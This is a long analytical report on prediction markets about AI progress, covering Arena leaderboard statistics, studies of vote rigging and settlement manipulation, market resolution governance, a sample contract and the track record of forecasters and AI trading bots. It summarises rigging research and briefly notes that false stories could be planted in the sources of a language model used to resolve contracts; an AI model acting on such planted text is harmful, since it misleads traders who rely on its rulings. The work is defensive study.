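A visitor to Arena types a request, sees answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so voters can't favour a famous brand. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a score from which one can calculate how often it should beat any other:

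chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

On 24 November 2026, Google's models held the first three places, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. The rating formula predicts that the first model would beat the second 51.6% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% at the usual level of statistical confidence would take roughly 3,800 direct comparisons. The "best model" can therefore be one that voters prefer slightly more often than not.

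Voters also judge answers to their own questions, and they may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one that they can't check. Arena's separate coding rankings don't affect these contracts. Because the score is relative, the ranking would stay the same if every model improved equally.

The company that runs Arena also makes choices that affect the rankings. According to The Decoder, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed models from Google and OpenAI to users far more often than others, and removed 205 of 243 models without explanation. Arena rejected the findings. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites the same study as reporting that one developer privately tested 27 variants of a model. If chance typically moves a variant's score by five points either way, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about ten points too high until later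 votes correct it. That error is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between Google's top two models.

A contract on the score itself also depends on where the scale starts. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, and whoever fits the model chooses the starting point. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists contracts that pay if any model reaches a stated score by the end of 2026. If Arena moved the whole scale up by 20 points, some of these contracts could pay out even if no model had improved.

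Standard tests with fixed questions don't remove the uncertainty about which model ranks first. Khosravi and Huo examined five such benchmarks for leading models. When they required every pairwise ranking on a benchmark to hold at once with 95% confidence, they couldn't certify the order of the top two models on any of the five.

Google's price of 97% in late November was a forecast of Arena's leaderboard a few days later, and it was of little use to a regulator who wanted to know whether any model could do something dangerous.

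### How many votes it takes to change a rank

Two 2025 papers simulated attacks on copies of Arena's past votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank in a record of about 1.7 million votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated that changing the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences.

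Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, whom Min and colleagues had warned in September 2024. Arena already blocked bots, looked for malicious users and limited how fast anyone could vote. It then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the defences substantially increase the cost of an attack.

Later research suggests that the top of the main leaderboard is harder to move than those first figures imply. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 stored votes and raised some models by up to 45 places, but models already in second to fourth place were harder to move. The manipulation needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Gains of two or three places took under 2% of the votes. On Arena's text leaderboard,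 which has more than five million votes, that would be up to 100,000. Arena's code and search leaderboards have only about as many votes as the study's data, so a contract on one of them would be a much easier target.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model in one set of Arena data. Outsiders can't edit other people's votes, but deleting five votes had the same effect, and Arena deletes votes when it removes suspected cheats. An honest clean-up on the last day of the month could therefore decide who gets paid. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required a model to overtake its rival by more than the margins of error, it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

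Khosravi and Huo propose that leaderboards publish, beside each ranking, how many forged votes it could withstand. In a set of 1.8 million Arena votes, the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes, but one close pair near the top could not be ranked with confidence. In the long run, if a model wins a fraction ½ + δ of its comparisons with a rival, each genuine comparison lets its ranking withstand nearly 2δ more forged votes. For Google's first two models in November, that is about 300 forged votes for every 10,000 genuine comparisons between them.

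Fleisig and colleagues also suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and limiting how many similar models one developer can submit. They tested a formula that gives less weight to results among low-ranked models. With this formula, the largest gain from one form of manipulation fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

These studies all used stored votes, so they don't show that anyone has rigged Arena to win a bet, but the incentive exists. On 24 November, when Polymarket's price for Anthropic was 1.45%, anyone who bet on Anthropic and could put one of its models in first place would have received about 69 times their stake.

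### When traders moved the settlement price

A market on Bitcoin provides better evidence of traders moving a settlement source. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. After these contracts launched on 12 February 2026, large orders began reaching Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each window. Net buying or selling in those seconds rose by about 50%. Part of the resulting price change reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the orders weren't a response to real news.

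The researchers labelled a window as manipulated if its late trading was among the most unusual 10%. In ordinary windows, a side that Polymarket priced at 90% or more ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time. Such a side lost 34% of the time when a large late order went against it. The higher rate alone doesn't prove intent, since honest selling after bad news would also overturn some bets, but honest selling wouldn't explain the quick reversals.

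Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues chose these accounts partly for their profits in those windows, so some may have been lucky. The same accounts roughly broke even in the other windows.

A longer contract and an averaged settlement price each made a large difference. For contracts that ran for 15 minutes, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contracts on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The 921 accounts that the researchers flagged in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, and they made $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Any group chosen for past winnings tends to do worse later, but that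 doesn't explain why the reversals on Binance disappeared as well.

In a typical window, Binance's Bitcoin trading was about 30 times as large as trading in the contract, yet people still found it worthwhile to push the Bitcoin price. Polymarket's October contract on the best AI company drew $4.2 million and settled on votes from a free website.

### Making a source harder to distort

Sometimes one person inside the source can change how a contract settles. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which settled on maps from a research institute. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket paid YES, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a staff member. If the contract had required the map to show the town as captured for seven days in a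 row, the false advance would not have triggered a YES payout.

The table compares how such rules would work on a contract with a one-month window:

| Settlement rule | Distortion that lasts one day | Distortion that lasts all month |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at a published time | Works if well timed | Works |
| Average of 30 daily readings | Counts for one thirtieth | Works |
| One reading on a secret random day | Works one time in 30 | Works |
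| Two of three separate sources must agree | Works only on two sources at once | Works only on two sources at once |

Averaging a score over 30 days suits a yes-or-no contract better than reading it once on a random day. If someone manipulates the score for one day, the average moves by only a thirtieth as much, which will rarely change the answer, while a single random reading sometimes picks up the full change. A random date also creates new insiders, since somebody has to know it. It does stop a company from timing a specially tuned model for the check, and averaging readings from several random days gives most of the benefit of both rules.

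Forged votes on Arena stay in the total until somebody removes them, whereas a push to the Bitcoin price fades. Averaging over a month doesn't change this, but it forces an attacker to start earlier, which gives Arena more time to notice.

Using several sources helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three sources each have an independent 5% chance of a false reading, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.7%. Three leaderboards that all depend on volunteers' votes would be less independent, and sources that measure different abilities may disagree even when nobody cheats. A contract on the best model could include a "no clear leader" outcome, which would pay when the gap between the top two companies is smaller than the margins of error.

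### Broad milestones and announcements

A leaderboard is at least a definite number. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and nobody publishes a reading of it. Metaculus replaced the idea with a list of tests for its best-known question on the subject. One unified system must:

- hold up in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to find out whether it is human, and who can send it text, images and audio;
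- put together a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, using suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large academic test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Forecasters can predict these tests much more precisely than "general intelligence", but the answer depends on the hardest test. Leading models now do very well on written exams, so the forecast date may mostly reflect progress in robotics and somebody's willingness to organise the test. A system that could replace most office workers but couldn't build the car would not resolve the question. Requiring all the conditions together also pushes the date back. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by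 then is 41%.

Exchanges have also offered contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI by a given date. This avoids having to define AGI, but the contract then depends on what the company chooses to say. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI builds AGI in time. If the company would announce AGI 40% of the time when it had built it, and 5% of the time when it hadn't, the right price is 15.5%. If a new marketing strategy raised the 40% to 80%, the right price would be 27.5%, with no change in the technology.

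Even an announcement may be unclear, for example if a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company has AGI "by some definitions". The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 called for a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI, so a market contract would have to specify whether the declaration or the verification counts.

Precise rules can also produce answers that few people would accept. Kalshi settled a contract on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper published a higher one the next day. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a contract on the end of a US government shutdown. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but traders who had bet on that date lost because the official website used to settle the contract didn't change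 until the 13th. A contract on an AI release could go wrong the same way if it relied on a web page that the company updated a day late.

### Who decides

At Kalshi, staff decide whether an event meets the rules. This works for any kind of question and takes little time, but traders have to trust the exchange's judgement. A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show illustrates what can happen when the rules don't fit the event. The law firm Steptoe reports that trading on who would perform reached $47.3 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared in the background without a microphone, dancing and mouthing the words.

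Polymarket paid YES. Kalshi's rules excluded people who only danced or appeared on stage, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung. Kalshi used a clause that lets it settle unclear cases as it sees fit, and paid the last traded prices, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. One YES buyer complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The regulator replied that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

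Paying the last price spares traders a total loss, but it is a poor rule for a small AI market because a single purchase just before the freeze could set everyone's payout. The average price over an earlier period is much harder to manipulate.

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves, as with the site's market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is cheap and allows unusual questions, but the outcome depends on that person's honesty and patience.

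Polymarket leaves most decisions about outcomes to users of UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a deposit, and the proposal becomes final unless someone challenges it. The challenge period lasts two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Holders of UMA tokens vote on disputed cases over the next two to four days, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), whose data run to September 2026, describes the same procedure.

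Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they examined concerned proposals made too early, so the vote often corrects simple mistakes. But the vote has no protection against a dishonest majority, because the winning side defines the right answer and never loses its tokens. Voters may also have bet on the question, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large holders can influence results.

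Polymarket traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States in March 2025. Ukraine did not agree that month, but token holders voted to settle the contract as YES. According to Astral Codex Ten, YES holders pressed their case when few voters and no Polymarket staff were paying attention. An employee recommended NO two minutes before the vote closed, then changed the recommendation to match the result.

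Liu and colleagues would keep the vote for ordinary disputes but let anyone who posts a deposit appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take tokens from a dishonest majority of voters. For this to be safe, the tokens at risk would have to be worth at least as much as cheats could gain from a false result. They also propose paying people to check the evidence, since voters otherwise have little reason to study a difficult case. In their simulation with past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the contracts that met the safety condition needed at most about $120 in such payments under mid-range assumptions.

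Panels of experts seem better suited to AI capabilities, which often take skill to judge. For contracts that insure against a borrower's default, a committee of large firms already votes on whether a default has happened. Critics complain of the committee's secrecy and of conflicts of interest, since its members trade these contracts themselves. A panel for an AI contract can avoid such conflicts if its members don't trade and don't work for a lab, but experts with no ties to any lab are hard to find.

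The newest proposal is to let a language model decide how contracts resolve. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, argues for this on the website of a16z crypto, part of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial interest in blockchain companies and in Kalshi. Under Hall's scheme, whoever creates a contract chooses the exact model, instructions and permitted sources before trading starts, and records them on a blockchain. Nobody can bribe the model, and traders can study its behavior in advance. Hall accepts that the model may make mistakes and that someone could plant false stories in its sources, so he suggests starting with small contracts.

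The scheme has two further problems for AI milestones. The model's developer may be one of the companies the contract is about. The developer may also withdraw the model before a five-year contract ends, so the creator would need a model with downloadable weights to be sure of still being able to run it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* suggests a more modest role for language models, in which they handle routine cases and people decide the ambiguous ones.

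### A model contract

The contract below applies the lessons of these cases and covers one ability, repairing software. Its title is "Will an AI system on public sale repair 80% of unseen software faults in autumn 2027?" Two independent bodies run the tests.

| Contract text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. YES pays $1 if the chosen system repairs at least 320 of the 400 faults in the main test, including at least 150 of the 200 from each testing body. Otherwise NO pays $1. | A count avoids ties and rounding. One body can't bring about YES by leaking its faults. |
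| 2. The purpose is to find out whether an ordinary customer can buy an AI system that repairs unfamiliar software without human help. | The judges need a guide when the other clauses leave a case open. |
| 3. On 1 August 2027 the testing bodies list up to ten AI systems that they think could pass and that the US public can buy or download. | Listing systems when trading starts could leave out the eventual winner, as on Kalshi. |
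| 4. In August every listed system attempts the same 100 faults. The one that repairs the most enters the main test. If systems tie, the one that has been on sale longest enters. The bodies keep these results secret until the main test ends. | Only one system can pass, so a long list doesn't make a lucky YES more likely. |
| 5. After 1 August each body plants 200 new faults in working software for the main test and shows them to nobody else. | Developers can't train a system on the answers. |
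| 6. The system gets one attempt at each fault, with no human help, at most eight hours and at most $10 in charges. | More time or money could change the result. |
| 7. The bodies draw 20 secret days at random from September to November and test 20 faults on each, through ordinary paid accounts. If the system is unavailable, they use the next day it works. If its developer withdraws it, the runner-up attempts the remaining faults. | A developer can't prepare for a known date, give the testers a special version, or force NO by withdrawing the system. |
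| 8. A repair counts if the software passes checks that the bodies wrote beforehand. They can replace a mistaken check only before they see any answers to that fault. | Nobody can adjust the marking to suit a result. |
| 9. Three experts, whose names the exchange publishes before trading starts, confirm the count in writing by 15 December. A shareholder can appeal within five days by depositing $500, which the exchange returns if the appeal succeeds. Three other named experts then make the final decision. All six follow a clear clause as written, and use clause 2 if a clause is unclear. | An appeal can correct mistakes, and the deposit discourages hopeless ones. |
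| 10. If the test isn't complete by 15 December, the exchange waits until 31 March 2028. After that, each share pays its average price in July 2027. | Paying NO would reward anyone who disrupted the test. July prices come before it starts. |
| 11. The exchange can't change these clauses once trading starts. It can explain them, with a week's notice, if the explanation doesn't contradict them. | Traders need to know what they are buying. |
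| 12. Staff of the testing bodies, the experts and the developers of listed systems can't trade. | They may know or influence the result. |

Clause 4 can greatly affect the chance of YES. Suppose ten systems can each repair 78% of such faults, just short of the target. In a test of 400 faults, each has about an 18% chance of reaching the target of 320 by luck. If any of the ten could trigger YES, and their results were independent, the chance of YES would be about 87%, compared with 18% for a single entrant.

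Clause 1 would catch a leak that a check on the total alone would miss. A system that can repair 70% of the faults without the answers, but has seen all of one body's answers, would repair about 200 of that body's faults and 140 of the other's. The total of 340 is well above 320, but 140 is below the minimum of 150.

Spreading the test over 20 days limits what a developer can gain by cheating briefly. If a developer supplied a perfect system for one of the days, a system that normally repairs 70% would gain only 1.5 percentage points. Clause 10 lets a manipulator profit from pushing the July price, but only slightly. If there is a 2% chance that the test never finishes, raising the average price by ten cents brings an expected gain of a fifth of a cent per share.

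Running the systems would cost at most $14,000, but the sponsor would also have to pay people to plant 500 faults, write the checks and judge the result, which would probably cost far more. The contract's price would also be weak evidence about software faults that nobody planted, which can be harder to find and define. A sponsor with a larger budget could add a second contract on real faults that maintainers have just discovered, and compare the two prices.

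## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

Anyone can check a contract's price against the outcome once the contract settles, but most scored forecasts about AI come from survey respondents and panelists who staked nothing. Their accuracy is not a substitute for a record of market prices, because traders can skip questions and they lose money when they are wrong.

### Panels and surveys

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted would take six months tended to take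 six to 18 months.

Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
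| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most, so the typical panellist was further off. Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when an AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though confirming the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

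Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often forecasting halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. The second was expecting low benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. They tend to rise by a steady multiple, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts held up. Most people, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. If the survey and LEAP meant the same version of FrontierMath, the survey's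 respondents expected more progress by the end of 2025 than most LEAP forecasters expected by the end of 2026. The respondents probably already followed AI closely, and that seems to have mattered more than how they were asked.

### Many misses, one cause

These figures are best guesses, not probabilities, and good best guesses should be too low about half the time. Todd also gave ranges for five forecasts, and three of the outcomes fell inside them. If those were 80% ranges on unrelated questions, two or more misses would happen 26% of the time, so the two misses alone are weak evidence of poor calibration.

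But the questions were related, which makes any short record of AI forecasts hard to interpret. Suppose forecasters give each of ten benchmark targets a 30% chance of being reached this year, and eight are reached. If the questions were independent, the probability of eight or more being reached would be 0.16%, and the forecasts would look very poor. But suppose the forecasters saw a one-in-three chance that fast progress would continue, in which case each target had an 80% chance of being reached, and otherwise only a 5% chance. Each target still has a 30% chance overall, but the probability that eight or more are reached is now 23%. The ten results then mainly test a single judgement about whether fast progress would continue.

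Twenty contracts on twenty leaderboards in one year can't show whether an exchange's AI prices are calibrated. To find out, a sponsor needs questions from several years and from parts of the field that don't all speed up together.

### The olympiad market

The best-documented market on an AI milestone grew out of a disagreement in November 2021 between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their final probabilities for a gold by the 2025 contest as 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky.

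That post led to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold. An early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and expected the stake to stay locked up for years. The price reached about 69% in July 2024, on news that Google DeepMind's systems had performed at silver level. After OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, the price jumped to 85%, according to comments on the market from January 2025. It was still 82% that spring, although leading language models had just scored under 5% on the American national olympiad. Shortly before the July contest it was 45%, and 2,900 traders had traded about five million units of play money.

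Google DeepMind and OpenAI then each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that prediction markets had put a low probability on a gold that year. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved YES with Christiano's confirmation.

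The market's score depends on which day's price is used. The January price of 85% has a squared gap of 0.02, and the price of 45% just before the contest has one of 0.30, so the traders scored worse when they knew more. They may still have been sensible, since nobody could have known in advance which problems would be set. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were all easy or medium, which had happened in only one other year since 2000, while the sixth was very hard. Google's 2024 system had already solved a harder problem than any of the five. On a more typical exam, the AI systems might have solved one fewer problem, though the threshold for gold might also have been lower.

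The market did forecast the gold better than Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose argument it was about. Christiano had given it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%, and Christiano had agreed that a gold would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", the base-2 logarithm of 16% divided by 8%. By the same measure, the market's early price of 40% was 2.3 bits better than Christiano's forecast and 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's. This is one event, and the traders had read both forecasts before they bet. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and no AI solved it.

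Traders argued for months about what would count. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. The difference mattered because solutions appear online almost immediately, so a model trained that autumn could have seen them. In January 2025 two traders disagreed over whether o3 could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest would count. One trader refused to bet much because the market would resolve YES if either of two people thought the test was fair.

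Before the contest, Christiano ruled out partial credit and required the system to finish within the students' time limits. A company also couldn't run a hundred systems and report the best. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano would trust it not to have adjusted the system afterwards, unless there were clear signs that it had. The mathematician Terence Tao objected to comparisons of this sort because a team that fails can quietly withdraw. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from any company that hadn't disclosed its methods beforehand. For OpenAI's result, the market had to rely on the company's account and Christiano's willingness to accept it.

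Markets with similar titles paid out differently. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which specified time limits and a reporting deadline from the start, stood at 52% before the contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO because the winning models weren't open to the public. On Polymarket, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* drew 929 traders and $1 million, and YES last traded at a tenth of a cent. Its resolution sources were two olympiad challenges for AI, one of which required developers to publish their system before the contest.

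In the spring, one Manifold trader noticed that real-money prices were near 30% while Manifold's play-money prices were near 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about open-source AI. Anyone who treated the two prices as forecasts of the same event would have wrongly concluded that play money beat real money, because the traders were answering different questions.

### The comparison nobody has run

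No published test seems to compare the accuracy of market prices with that of panels, tournaments and surveys on the same AI questions at the same times. Todd's list contains no market prices, and the olympiad provides only one question.

Such a test needs a lot of questions. If the price is p and the true chance is q, the price's expected squared gap from the outcome is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A forecaster who knew q would score better by (p − q)², so an edge of 0.02 means prices are typically 14 points off, which is a large error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that about 350 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 over market prices. Detecting an edge of 0.01, which means prices are 10 points off, takes roughly four times as many.

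Even more questions are needed if they are related. If they come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 350 to about 1,300.

The organisers would have to finalise the questions before anyone forecast them and give everybody the same contract text. At set times, say 90, 30 and seven days before settlement, they would record the market price, the panel's median, the combined tournament forecast and an AI system's forecast. They should add a plain extrapolation of the recent trend, since Todd's account suggests this would have beaten most of the experts. The panel and the AI system would have to work without seeing the price, because otherwise a close match might only mean they had copied it. When calculating the margin of error, the organisers would treat questions that depend on the same lab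 or release as one group.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become serious competitors to human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
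| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, and a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 61% and giving it 50%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. The questions cover more than AI, so the scores don't measure how well Metaculus or the bots forecast AI.

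De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test in July, and that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of these bots, but the rankings are public. In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems were about six months from matching the best professionals. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that specialised systems already equalled or beat them on ordinary questions, and that general models were about six months behind. Alexander considers it unsettled whether AI can make good conditional forecasts, such as how a law would change the chance of an accident.

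### AI systems as traders

A model can match good forecasters without beating market prices, and the direct evidence on trading is less favorable to models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8%, and the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Profit depends on the timing and size of bets as well as on forecasts, so these losses don't prove that the forecasts were worse than the prices, but they do show that an exchange couldn't yet count on such programs to make enough money to keep trading.

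Still, cheap programs could help in markets where people have too little to gain from working out the right price. *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, Polymarket's successor to the 2025 contract, had drawn about $6,000 from 99 traders. Within one day, one trader bought YES at 71.7 cents and another bought NO at 17 cents, equivalent to selling YES at 83 cents. Four days later, two and a half YES shares traded at 60 cents. If the right price was 75 cents, the buyer's expected profit was about 38 cents, too little for an expert to study the contract.

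A sponsor's subsidy affects whether traders can profit by correcting a price. Suppose a sponsor funds an automated market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, and the right price is 50%. A person whose research takes $50 worth of their time can't expect to profit by correcting the price until it reaches about 90%, but a program whose forecast costs 25 cents can once the price is 3.5 points off.

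That assumes the program knows the right price. If the program's typical error is s and the price's is d, moving the price to the program's estimate earns about 200(d² − s²) dollars near 50%. When the price is ten points off, a program that is typically five points off gains $1.50, one that is ten points off gains nothing, and one that is 15 points off loses $2.50. Programs that are less accurate than the price should therefore run out of money. In a neglected market, however, a bad program may first make the price less accurate, and the price stays wrong until a better trader arrives.

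Programs make research less expensive, but traders' money is still tied up until a contract settles, so small price errors on contracts that settle years away still wouldn't be worth correcting. A program that reads public sources also has no protection against trading with a lab employee who already knows the answer.

The larger danger is that many programs will make the same error, because most of them run on the same few models and use the same news. The table gives the typical error of their average forecast if each forecast is typically ten points off.

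| Number of programs | If their errors are unrelated | If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 274 | 0.6 points | 7.8 points |

In Wilson's data, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Weak bots lowered the average, and the number of bots didn't make up for it. Bots could also easily make the same mistake about a contract's wording. The 2026 olympiad contract names the same two sources as the 2025 one, so bots that relied on the title would all overpay for YES, and their agreement would look like a consensus.

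They may also share a mistaken view of AI itself. A model learns from text written before its training ended, and most of the forecasts in that text predicted slower progress than occurred. The model could easily repeat the error that Todd found in people.

Some forecasting programs are trained on the market prices they are supposed to correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained a small model on 512 of Polymarket's busiest questions, using the current price as the right answer. Prices can be useful for training because single outcomes are noisy. A forecaster who correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six still looks wrong whenever it does. The small model ended up closer to market prices than a much larger one, but this measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy. If the market overprices unlikely outcomes, a model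 trained this way will learn to overprice them too.

A sponsor who wants an independent forecast to compare with the market price should ask how the forecasting program's makers trained it and whether it can see the market. Showing it the price will usually improve its score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that earlier models' Brier scores on ForecastBench improved from 0.136 to 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. Their own measure subtracts the program's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so a program that merely repeats the price scores zero. The sponsor should also ask traders which models their programs run on, and treat twenty accounts that use the same model as much closer to one trader than to twenty.

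## Trials by companies and governments that used market prices

Several companies and government agencies have run their own prediction markets and compared the prices with their existing forecasts. The prices were usually somewhat more accurate, but managers and officials seldom changed a decision because of them.

### Sales forecasts and deadlines

Between 1996 and 1999, Hewlett-Packard ran twelve markets, nearly all on the monthly sales of its products (Chen and Plott, 2002, *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*). The organisers divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten ranges and issued a share for each, which paid $1 if the actual figure fell in that range. Between 7 and 26 people traded for a week, at lunchtime and in the evenings so that the market wouldn't distract them from work. Most worked in marketing and finance. About five came from the company's research laboratory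 and knew little about sales, but they gave the others someone to trade with. The company supplied everyone's starting money.

Eight of the twelve markets had an official company forecast. The market was closer to the actual figure in six of them, and its average error was 19.8%, against 22.0% for the official forecasts. In all eight, traders put most of the probability on the correct side of the official figure. However, six of the eight markets came from two weeks of trading in 1997, so they are far from independent tests. Traders also couldn't supply information that none of them had. For one product, the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market's was 1,794, but the company sold only 1,152.

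The official forecast was a weak benchmark in one respect, because Hewlett-Packard also used it to set sales quotas and pay, which gave managers reasons to skew it. However, Chen and Plott heard that the official forecasters had sometimes looked at the market first, which would have narrowed the gap between the two.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) is the largest study of company markets. It covers Google, Ford and a basic materials manufacturer anonymized as Firm X, which a public draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies as Koch Industries.

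| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005 to 2007 | 2010 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main questions | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Prices, economic figures, politics |
| Trading method | Order book | Hanson's logarithmic rule | Hanson's logarithmic rule |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
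| Typical error, compared with in-house forecast | 15% smaller | 14% smaller | 4% to 5% smaller |

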